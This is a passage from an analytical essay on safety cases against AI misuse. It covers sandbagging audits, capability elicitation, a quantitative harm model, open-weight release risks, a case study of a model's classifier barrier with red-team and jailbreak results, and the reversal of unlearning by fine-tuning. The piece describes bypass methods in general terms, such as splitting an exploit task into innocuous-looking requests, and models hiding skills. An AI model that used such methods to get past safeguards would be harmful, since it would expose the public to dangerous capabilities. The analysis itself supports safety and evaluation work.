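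In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) worked with two locked versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. One correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in both, while prompting was unreliable and extra training against refusals produced no improvement. The refusal result may be the most useful for developers, who commonly measure danger with a helpful-only model (one without refusal training). It suggests that a skill hidden in some other way could stay hidden in that model too. However, demonstrations sometimes improved ordinary models as well, so a better score after training doesn't prove that anything was hidden.

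Barnett and Thiergart doubt that tests can ever set an upper limit on what a model can do. In one evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The first result contained no sign that it had missed so much. Testers find more when they change a model's weights than when they only write prompts, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for adversarial fine-tuning before any open release. But the highest score a tester reaches is still only a lower limit on what a more skilled tester could reach.

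I would not take this to rule out inaccessibility arguments, and neither should a regulator.

Misuse depends more on what people can get out of a model than on its full potential. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle show what people can get out of it, if testers reliably got more than attackers did. A company that keeps the weights private has a real advantage, because its red team can work on the unprotected model, which amateurs cannot access. Once the weights are public, attackers have nearly the same access as the testers.

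The institute's warning about scores near a threshold also applies to barriers. If attackers have $30,000 and the cheapest attack the red team found costs $1 million, the claim would hold even if the testers had missed a route thirty times cheaper. But if the cheapest attack they found costs $40,000, missing a route 25% cheaper would make the claim false.

### From a barrier to an amount of harm

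Taken literally, the premise that every route takes too much effort is stricter than a safety case needs. Some attackers are more patient or luckier than others, and a few will get through. Clymer and colleagues therefore estimate how much harm those few would add. Their hypothetical developer runs a hosted assistant with refusals, classifiers, identity checks and account bans. A red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long it takes to get each one. When a red-teamer does something that would get an account banned, the developer adds the time a real attacker would need to obtain a new account.

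The added harm per year, *U*, is

$$U=aD\int_0^\infty\big[p_{\text{post}}(t)-p_{\text{none}}(t)\big]\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected harm if one succeeds. The function *f_T*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The chance of success after time *t* is *p*post with the protected assistant and *p*none without any assistant. Safeguards enter the model as a delay:

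$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

An attacker who makes *r* requests at a rate of *Q* per day would need *r*/*Q* days with the unprotected assistant, whose success curve is *p*pre. Getting past the safeguards takes a further *E*(*r*) days. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. If the safeguards add 60 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 80 as they would otherwise have had on day 20, and many attackers will have given up before day 80.

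A simpler version shows how the parts combine. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| People who make a serious attempt each year | 50 |
| Chance that each one crosses the barrier | 2% |
| Added chance of success for someone who crosses | 1 percentage point |
| Deaths if an attempt succeeds | 1,000 |

The expected added harm is 50 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 deaths a year. With no barrier it would be 500, so the barrier prevents 98% of the harm.

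A barrier can stop nearly everyone and still be far too weak if the harm is large enough. Here, the remaining ten expected deaths a year represent a 1% chance each year of an event that kills 1,000 people. Buhl and colleagues gave a chance below one in ten million as an example of a safety objective, and this barrier misses it by a factor of 100,000.

The inputs are also very uncertain. Nobody has good data on the added chance of success, and if it were 10 percentage points instead of 1, the answer would be 100 deaths. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement for such figures and call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution produces false alarms. The calculation is still useful for working out how strong the barrier must be. If the added chance of success might be ten times higher, the barrier can let through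 only 0.2% of attackers instead of 2% to keep the harm at the same level, and a red team can test for that.

### Keeping the claim true

A barrier that holds on release day may not hold for long, because many more people then start looking for ways around it. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer keeps paying a red team to look for them too, and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated someone publishing a jailbreak that works on every request. In the simulation, risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans.

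The three months come from example settings, and Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about harms that take only days. The developer also has to be willing to withdraw a model, and Goemans and colleagues list commercial pressure against doing so as one of their defeaters. Companies do sometimes withdraw models, though. OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025 after outside testers found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026.

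### One copy is enough

None of this is possible with open weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast the GPT-4o reversal with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but could not recall or repair copies already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise notes that developers cannot force safety updates onto every copy. The barrier a model has at release therefore has to withstand every method of getting past it that is invented afterwards.

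The model by Clymer and colleagues assumes that attempts are independent, so one attacker's success does not help the others. Open weights violate this assumption, because someone who recovers a capability can upload the altered model and spare everyone else the work. If recovery costs $100,000, the first person pays that, and later users pay only for a download and a computer to run it on. Protection against all attackers therefore depends on the cost of the cheapest successful attempt.

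If *n* people each have a chance *q* of crossing the barrier, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For the 50 attackers in the example, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If whoever succeeds shares the result immediately and all the others can find it, the expected harm is 0.64 × 50 × 0.01 × 1,000, or about 320 deaths a year instead of 10. The barrier is as hard for each person to cross as before, but it now prevents about a third of the harm instead of 98%.

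Even that is optimistic, because the first person to cross need not want to hurt anyone. A hobbyist who dislikes safeguards might remove them, or a researcher might publish an altered model to prove a point. If 1,000 such people try, each with the same 2% chance, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and the expected harm returns to 500. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. For open weights, then, the relevant budget is that of the most capable person who might publish the result, and a red team modelled on lone amateurs is much too weak.

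People also share jailbreaks for hosted models, but the developer can block those once they become known, whereas an altered copy of an open model keeps working.

The example exaggerates how easily a recovered capability spreads. Attackers have to find the altered model, trust that it works and have the hardware to run it. A site that hosts the model can take it down, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies. The effort needed for the first recovery could also be high enough to deter everyone, which is why researchers' measurements of that effort in models trained on filtered data are so important.

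A developer can also argue from marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a broad consensus that the risk of an open release should be judged against what people can already do with other models and technologies. If an equally capable model is already free to download, the release adds almost nothing to the chance that someone succeeds in causing harm, and so adds almost no harm. That may be a good reason to release a model, but it doesn't depend on the model having a barrier.

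## Blocking a capability at the interface: one model released in two forms

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was open to anyone, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted organisations, at first the members of Project Glasswing, who defend widely used software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), both have the same weights. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that keep users from its strongest abilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards for Mythos users.

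In April Anthropic had restricted a similar model, Mythos Preview, to selected partners because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough. It released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 is somewhat more capable than Mythos Preview, so the case for a public release depended on the new barrier. By the definitions given earlier, Fable 5's dangerous abilities are suppressed, because users' requests go to the complete model, which can answer any harmful request the classifiers miss.

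### What happens to a request

Anthropic describes the cyber safeguards in the most detail. A request goes through these steps:

1. As Fable 5 works on the request, a probe checks the model's internal signals for patterns associated with cyber activity. It does this for all traffic. (Unlike activation steering, the probe only reads the signals.)
2. If the probe flags the exchange, a second language model, trained as a classifier, examines the conversation. Its verdict and the probe's result together determine whether Fable 5 may continue.
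3. If the answer is no, the next step depends on how the user is connected. On Claude's website and apps, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Software that connects to Fable 5 directly gets an error with a reason, unless its developer has chosen to have Opus 4.8 take over.
4. Anthropic keeps the traffic for 30 days so that it can look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests.

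Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy Fable 5's skills by training another model on its answers, and work on building rival frontier models.

An attacker who triggers a classifier on the website still gets help from Opus 4.8. The barrier is meant to hold the public to what an already released model can do, and its value therefore depends on how far apart the two models are. Anthropic's tests without safeguards give some idea:

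| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a working exploit for flaws in the Firefox browser | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Average share of the stages reached in exploiting Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Known software flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The models differ greatly at writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for Firefox, but very little at reproducing known flaws. A bypass that only gets Fable 5 to find ordinary bugs therefore gives an attacker little that Opus 4.8 would not.

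With the safeguards on, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs of the Chrome test, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody in those runs was trying to hide what they were doing. Because of the delay, Fable 5 had usually done some work before the classifiers intervened, and a real attacker could keep that work.

### Anthropic's case for release

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare, world-leading specialist a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

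Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. On a virology test with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic relies on safeguards rather than on a claim that the model is incapable. These are classifiers, checks on the users exempted from them, a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find ways past the safeguards, plans for responding quickly to jailbreaks, and protection of the weights against theft. With these in place, Anthropic considers the catastrophic risk low but not negligible.

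For CB-2, Anthropic does argue that the model lacks the capability, but it says this judgement is much less clear than for earlier models. The strongest evidence against it came from an exercise with six teams, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

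Six teams are too few to settle much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the specialists did slightly better in a similar exercise the company ran with five teams for the next version of the model. But the graders still could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, so the model seems to make up for much of the missing expertise, at least on this task.

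However, reviewers found that Mythos 5 rarely produced original ideas and sometimes went ahead with plans after identifying flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan biological attacks, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work, so its assessment of the model could be wrong in either direction.

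The AI Security Institute's warning about scores close to a threshold applies here. If Anthropic has slightly misjudged the model or the threshold, the inability argument for CB-2 fails and only the barrier is left. Anthropic evidently saw this, because it added new classifiers that cover most of biology even though it had concluded that the model was below CB-2. It judges that the classifiers significantly reduce the risk. The card does not estimate how much they reduce expected harm, although the quantitative misuse model described earlier was designed to produce such an estimate.

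### How long the barrier holds

Anthropic distinguishes between task-specific jailbreaks, which get the model to complete one forbidden task, and universal jailbreaks, which unblock most or all of them. The distinction matters because someone with a task-specific jailbreak has to start again for each new task, and every failed attempt gives Anthropic another chance to notice. In a test of an earlier classifier system, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got answers to all ten, which no participant achieved.

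Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic and outside testers attacked its cyber safeguards. Some of them worked on Opus 4.8 fitted with very similar safeguards:

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single questions about cyberattacks |
| AISI | Fable 5 | About two more days | Some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete one |
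| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | One Firefox exploit, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No jailbreaks |

Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns on each task and backtrack whenever the safeguards blocked it. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. This large drop on the same measure is probably the best evidence that the new barrier is stronger than the old ones.

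The barrier's absolute strength is harder to determine. AISI did in a few hours what 1,000 hours of public effort had mostly failed to do, though the two were not attempting quite the same thing, and people in the bug bounty could not automate their attacks or go back after a block. Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and none got Fable 5 to answer a harmful cyber question, so testing with known jailbreaks clearly missed something that skilled people could find in a few hours. AISI cautioned that its results were provisional and that the time it took did not measure how robust the safeguards were.

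AISI's red team needed at most a few hours of work to recover the model's blocked answers to single cyber questions. Nobody had reliably completed a long attack by the time of release, so the effort required for one was unknown. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand top experts for several days. A government or an organised criminal group can easily supply a few days of expert work, so the classifiers alone can't keep them out.

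The argument depends on what Anthropic does after someone gets past the block. In its launch announcement, Anthropic says it wants any remaining universal jailbreak to be so slow and costly that it can detect and stop the attack before anyone uses the jailbreak on a large scale. This is a reasonable plan against a hacking campaign, which takes many requests over time. It would work less well against someone who needs only a few answers about a pathogen, because that person may already have them by the time Anthropic closes the account.

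All of these tests were on the cyber safeguards. The card has no comparable hours or success rates for attacks on the biology classifiers, although Anthropic is least sure of the model's limits in biology.

### Why the weights have to stay secret

Anthropic concedes that a determined and well-resourced state "could have a significant chance of accessing unsafeguarded Mythos 5 biological capabilities", for example by stealing the weights. A thief would not need a jailbreak, because a stolen copy is in effect an open-weight model, without the classifiers, account bans or 30-day records of Anthropic's service.

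The argument therefore depends on weight security as well as on the classifiers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over a year a state has a 5% chance of getting past the classifiers, a 20% chance of stealing the weights, and a 5% chance of taking over the account of an approved Mythos user. If these are independent, its chance of reaching the capability is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 28%. Perfect classifiers would lower that only to 24%. A novice has almost no chance of stealing the weights, so the classifiers matter far more for novices. Evidence that Fable 5 resists jailbreaks is good support for the claim about novices but provides very little support for a claim about states.

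Anthropic gives two reasons for releasing the model anyway. It doesn't believe that such states are currently making this a priority, and it doesn't think the risk of such access is higher than for other models already on the market. The first reason could stop being true without any change to the model, and a state might take more interest because the model is so capable. The second is an argument from marginal risk. Other companies' weights may be just as easy to steal, but they are a fair substitute only if those models are about as good at biology. Overall, Anthropic considers the risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons low but higher than for any of its previous models, with significant uncertainty.

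### The directive of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

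The order apparently resulted from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic described this as a narrow jailbreak that gave no "Mythos-specific uplift". It wrote that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic complied with the order but objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would practically stop new releases by the leading companies.

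Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account than the first statement, adding that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. This fits the results in the system card, where Mythos 5 was hardly better than Opus 4.8 at reproducing known vulnerabilities.

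The government's reasoning is harder to establish because, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, it has not made the order public. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. When the restrictions ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). His statement doesn't explain what was wrong with the safeguards or what would have been good enough.

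The government still had a decent case for caution. Amazon's examples were harmless, but a few examples can't show how much more the same method could get from the model. Anthropic answered that the method had not exposed any of the model's unique abilities. The company had reviewed the evidence closely, but it had an interest in the outcome, and the government could not yet have checked its account on 12 June. A short suspension while someone independent tested the method on harder tasks would have been easy to defend.

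The actual order was an odd way to do this, because a jailbreak works equally well for users of any nationality. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose cyber safeguards Anthropic had already lifted for its partners, so they had none to bypass. Perhaps the government was worried about who had access to the capability at all, and the Amazon report only prompted it to act.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the new safeguards and those in place when the order went out, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

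### Which bypasses should count

The dispute was partly about facts but mostly about which standard to apply. A regulator could require that nobody has found any bypass, that nobody has found a universal one, or that no known bypass adds to the harm people could do anyway.

The first standard is stricter than a safety case needs, and no developer can meet it at present. Anthropic suspects that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is impossible for any company, and AISI had broken through the safeguards in hours before the launch.

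The second standard is practical, and Anthropic could truthfully say in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But the number of tasks a jailbreak unblocks is an imperfect measure of the harm it could do. A narrow jailbreak could be disastrous if it unblocked the most harmful task, and a universal jailbreak would do little harm on a weak model. Anthropic also expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak.

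Anthropic mainly defends the third standard, and after the dispute it began turning that standard into a scale. In a draft written with several Glasswing partners, Anthropic proposes rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily attackers could learn of it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 regardless of the other factors. Reviewers may raise a rating if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it.

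The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner can detect it.

This standard is the closest to what a safety case has to show. Its weakness is that each company can excuse a bypass by pointing to what other companies' models already do, and the amount of help that counts as nothing new grows as all the models improve. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 produced working exploits in 8.8% of attempts. Less than three months later, its successor, Opus 5, did so in 52.4%. Opus 5 has cyber safeguards too, so the public can't freely use all of that ability. A fair baseline would be what people can actually get from other models, which someone has to measure again with each release.

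Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. People can also disagree about whether a given bypass stays within that margin. Anthropic regards the Amazon bypass as a minor intrusion into it, involving only routine defensive work. The categories Anthropic published afterwards do place finding flaws that other models can also find within the margin. However, they put developing exploits in a high-risk category that Fable 5 is supposed to block, and Fable 5 had written a demonstration exploit. Anthropic has a good argument that the code was harmless, but its classifiers had apparently let through a kind of work they were meant to stop.

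### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic's early data suggested that the safeguards would affect fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5. But the safeguards affect some users much more than others, because Anthropic chose to send most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. If 2% of all sessions were about biology and all of them went to Opus 4.8, biologists would hardly get to use Fable 5 in their own field, even though the overall figure would be small.

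Users quickly noticed the filters. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of biology questions that triggered a handover "sometimes comically" broad. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* also found the filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, though it defended Anthropic's right to use them. Anthropic had warned that the filters were stricter than ideal because it wanted to release the model quickly.

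The standard test for excessive caution missed the problem almost entirely. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless questions about sensitive subjects when Anthropic tested it without a system prompt. One likely reason is that a handover gives the user an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal. That answer may be adequate for a student, but a researcher could lose a great deal by not getting Mythos 5, which Anthropic's protein designers found sped up parts of their work about tenfold.

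The new classifier that ended the June dispute let Anthropic block one technique almost completely within weeks, but it also flagged more of programmers' harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Business customers also had to accept 30-day storage of their data.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If most of the blocked requests were harmless, this removed little protection. Still, a safety case written in June described a wider barrier than the one in use by August, and its evidence needs to be reviewed whenever the developer changes what is blocked.

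### Versions 5.1 and 5.2, and access for vetted users

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again with identical weights. It kept the biology safeguards but now let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text programmers write. It still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with because they lack the source. The underlying model had meanwhile improved and produced a working Firefox exploit in 98% of attempts.

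Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, however, the testers divided a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without telling Fable 5.1 what they were for. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, after a weaker model had supplied the missing part. Anthropic points out that its policy allows each request, but this means an attacker can get some of the benefit of the blocked capability even when the classifiers work as intended. Anthropic had found no critical-severity jailbreak in this version, but a rating for single jailbreaks may not be the best measure of an attack in which every request is permitted.

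Anthropic offers vetted access to people with a good reason to use the blocked abilities. It had exempted some users from its classifiers before Fable 5, and says it checked by hand whether their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and had good information security. The last check matters because anyone who steals an approved user's login gets that user's access. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch criminal markets for leaked logins.

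Anthropic removes the safeguards one subject at a time. In the biology programme planned in June, approved researchers would get the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. A hacker who stole a biologist's account would therefore get no special help from it. Anthropic has also put Mythos 5.1 inside Claude Security, a product for business customers that scans their code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. Those customers benefit from the model's cyber skills but can't give it any task they like.

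Version 5.2 came out on 9 November in the same two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, which Anthropic had recently expanded. Expansion gives more legitimate users access, but it also adds people who could misuse their access or lose control of it. If each approved organisation had a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one doing so in a year would be 2% with 20 organisations and 86% with 2,000. Anthropic can close a misused account once it notices, and its 30-day records cover Mythos users too. If someone ran a stolen copy of the weights, Anthropic would have no account to close and no records of the use.

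## Unlearning, and what fine-tuning brings back

A developer can protect stolen or downloaded copies of a model only by changing the weights themselves. The usual method is unlearning, in which the developer trains the finished model further to try to remove its knowledge of one subject and leave the rest intact. This costs far less than training a new model without the unwanted data. Unlearning can lower a model's WMDP score almost to the guessing rate of 25%, but showing that the knowledge is gone is much harder.

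### How RMU works

The best-known method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP. It acts on the model's internal signals rather than its answers. Each layer of a language model produces a representation of every token (a word or part of a word), which is a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer works on. RMU trains the model to produce meaningless representations at one early layer whenever the text concerns the dangerous subject.

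The developer needs a forget set of text on that subject and a retain set of text that the model should handle as before. For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers as the forget set and Wikipedia articles as the retain set. RMU then adjusts the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\big\|h_\theta(x_f)-c\,u\big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big\|h_\theta(x_r)-h_{\theta_0}(x_r)\big\|^2$$

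- *x_f* and *x_r* are pieces of text from the forget set and the retain set.
- *h_θ* is the representation at the chosen layer in the model under training, and *h_θ₀* is the representation in the original model.
- *u* is a random direction that stays fixed during training. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it as a vector of length 1 whose entries come from a uniform random draw.
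- *c* sets how far to push in that direction, and *α* sets how much weight the retain set gets.

An example with two numbers per representation shows the trade-off. Suppose *c u* is (3, 4) and a sentence about a virus has the representation (1, 2). The first term is (1 − 3)² + (2 − 4)² = 8, and training pushes it toward zero. Suppose this also moves a cake recipe's representation from (2, 1) to (2, 1.5). That adds 0.25 to the second term, but with *α* = 100 the penalty is 25, so training favors changes that leave the recipe's representation where it was.

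The unlearning method RMU works well as measured by exam scores. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%, while its score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell by only one percentage point.

Łucki and colleagues also looked inside the edited model, giving it a question containing the word "virulence". From the token "vir" onwards, the representations at the last edited layer all pointed in nearly the same direction, which didn't happen in the original model. The edited model was also very sensitive to harmless keywords. When asked how to protect against bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, then wrote "hand sananitizer", and soon produced nonsense. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*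 (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical explanation: pushing representations towards a random target lowers the model's confidence in each next token, so its answers come out wrong or meaningless.

A model in this state will fail a biology exam whether or not it still contains the knowledge. RMU edits only some early layers, up to layer 7 in a version of Zephyr-7B that has more than 30. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that trains the model to add a fixed random vector to the original representation instead of replacing it. Zephyr-7B's WMDP score still fell from 54.4% to 25.6%. A model that met this target exactly would retain the whole original signal, and subtracting the vector would recover it.

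### Telling recovery from relearning

A model's score may rise after fine-tuning because it recovered old knowledge or because it learned the answers from the fine-tuning data. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) separates the two by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. The researchers applied unlearning to all of the facts, then fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Since the training facts contain nothing about the test facts, above-chance accuracy on the test must come from information that was still in the weights after unlearning.

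The method defines removal exactly. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer (1948), the weights should look the same as they would if the answer were 1949. Deeb and Roger write this as *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0, where *Y* is the answer, *U*(*θ*) is the unlearned model, and *I* is mutual information, the amount one quantity reveals about another.

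The experiments used RMU and two other unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. One of the other two methods trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, and the second trains it on wrong answers. The tests covered historical dates, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each test had 628 items for retraining (T) and 157 for scoring (V). After training on T, the unlearned models' scores on V were at least 88% of the original model's score after the same training.

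That figure is a ratio of exam scores, so it slightly overstates how much knowledge came back. If the original model scores 60% on a four-choice test, a model that had lost all the relevant knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing, and the ratio would be 42% rather than zero. In this example, a ratio of 88% means a score of about 53%. That is roughly four-fifths of the original model's margin over guessing, which is still far too much for a developer to say the knowledge was removed.

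Deeb and Roger also found a problem with how some researchers test new unlearning methods. These researchers fine-tune a model on invented facts and then unlearn them. Such facts seem easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, so a method can look stronger in these tests than it would against real dangerous knowledge.

Łucki and colleagues took a different precaution and fine-tuned on text with little or no connection to the exam. They compared RMU with a second unlearning method, negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes unwanted answers less likely, and with ordinary refusal training on the same hazardous topics. The figures are WMDP biology scores, against 64.4% for the unprotected model:

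| What the testers did | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuned on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Put an optimised string of text before each question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleted between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

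Ten harmless examples can't have taught the model the answers to a whole biology exam, so RMU had only suppressed that knowledge. Fine-tuning reversed RMU more completely than it reversed refusal training. NPO resisted fine-tuning better in most of these tests, but it had also lowered the model's score on the general exam by six points. All three protections failed entirely after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from the retain set. Most of this evidence comes from one small model and one multiple-choice exam. The testers also found that a model could regain its score while its written answers remained poor, so an attacker might gain less than the scores suggest.

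### Proud and Fram's experiments

Two years later, Proud and Fram asked whether any existing method could produce an edit that a developer could apply after a test had flagged a dangerous skill, that would survive attacks on the weights, and that would leave neighbouring skills intact. No method met all three requirements. For safety, they used harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills, including capital cities, the directors of invented films and the programming language Perl. Their models were public and had between 67 million and 8 billion parameters.

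In one experiment, Proud and Fram trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse geography questions, and to give a plausible wrong answer if someone stripped the refusals away. Both copies refused all 159 test questions. Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model suggest possible answers, asked the protected model about each one (for example, whether Toronto is the capital of Canada), and compared how strongly it leaned towards "yes". When the right answer was among the suggestions, the protected models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for an unprotected model.

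Proud and Fram point out that an attacker would have gained nothing from this. Over all 159 questions, the protected models found the right answer 83.7% of the time, while the small model's most common suggestion was right 85.2% of the time. Proud and Fram had also looked at some of these facts while planning the experiment. The result is good evidence that the knowledge was still there, but not that it was useful to anyone. These two models had also learned to refuse and mislead rather than to forget. Proud and Fram tried RMU on similar facts in 24 configurations, and all of them damaged other abilities more than the limit they had set. Even so, in the eight configurations with the deepest edits, the yes-or-no method picked out the true answer for every fact tested.

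A skill like programming is a better stand-in for dangerous work than a list of capitals, and Proud and Fram graded it by running the model's programs. When they applied RMU to a single layer, in all five runs they could stop at a point where the model's success rate in Perl had fallen by about half and the other skills they measured were within limits. Training on eight Perl programs then restored at least half of what each model had lost. This test is less strict than Deeb and Roger's because the training examples were in Perl, but eight programs are very few to learn a language from.

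Editing more layers caused a different problem. In one run on all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems solved fell slowly for hundreds of steps and then dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% within six steps. A developer can hardly stop at a chosen level during so sharp a drop. In three of five further all-layer runs, the success rate in Bash fell by more than the 10 points allowed before Perl reached the target. Five new runs with Bash added to the retain set all failed in the same way.

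They also found that how well a model predicts text is a poor guide to whether it can still perform a task. When the probability they gave to correct Perl code had fallen by the same amount, models edited with NPO wrote only 8–15% fewer working programs, while models edited with RepNoise, a method that pushes representations towards random noise, wrote 76–93% fewer. Any measure based on prediction could therefore mislead, including the compute ratio described earlier.

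### Edits that disappear in the released file

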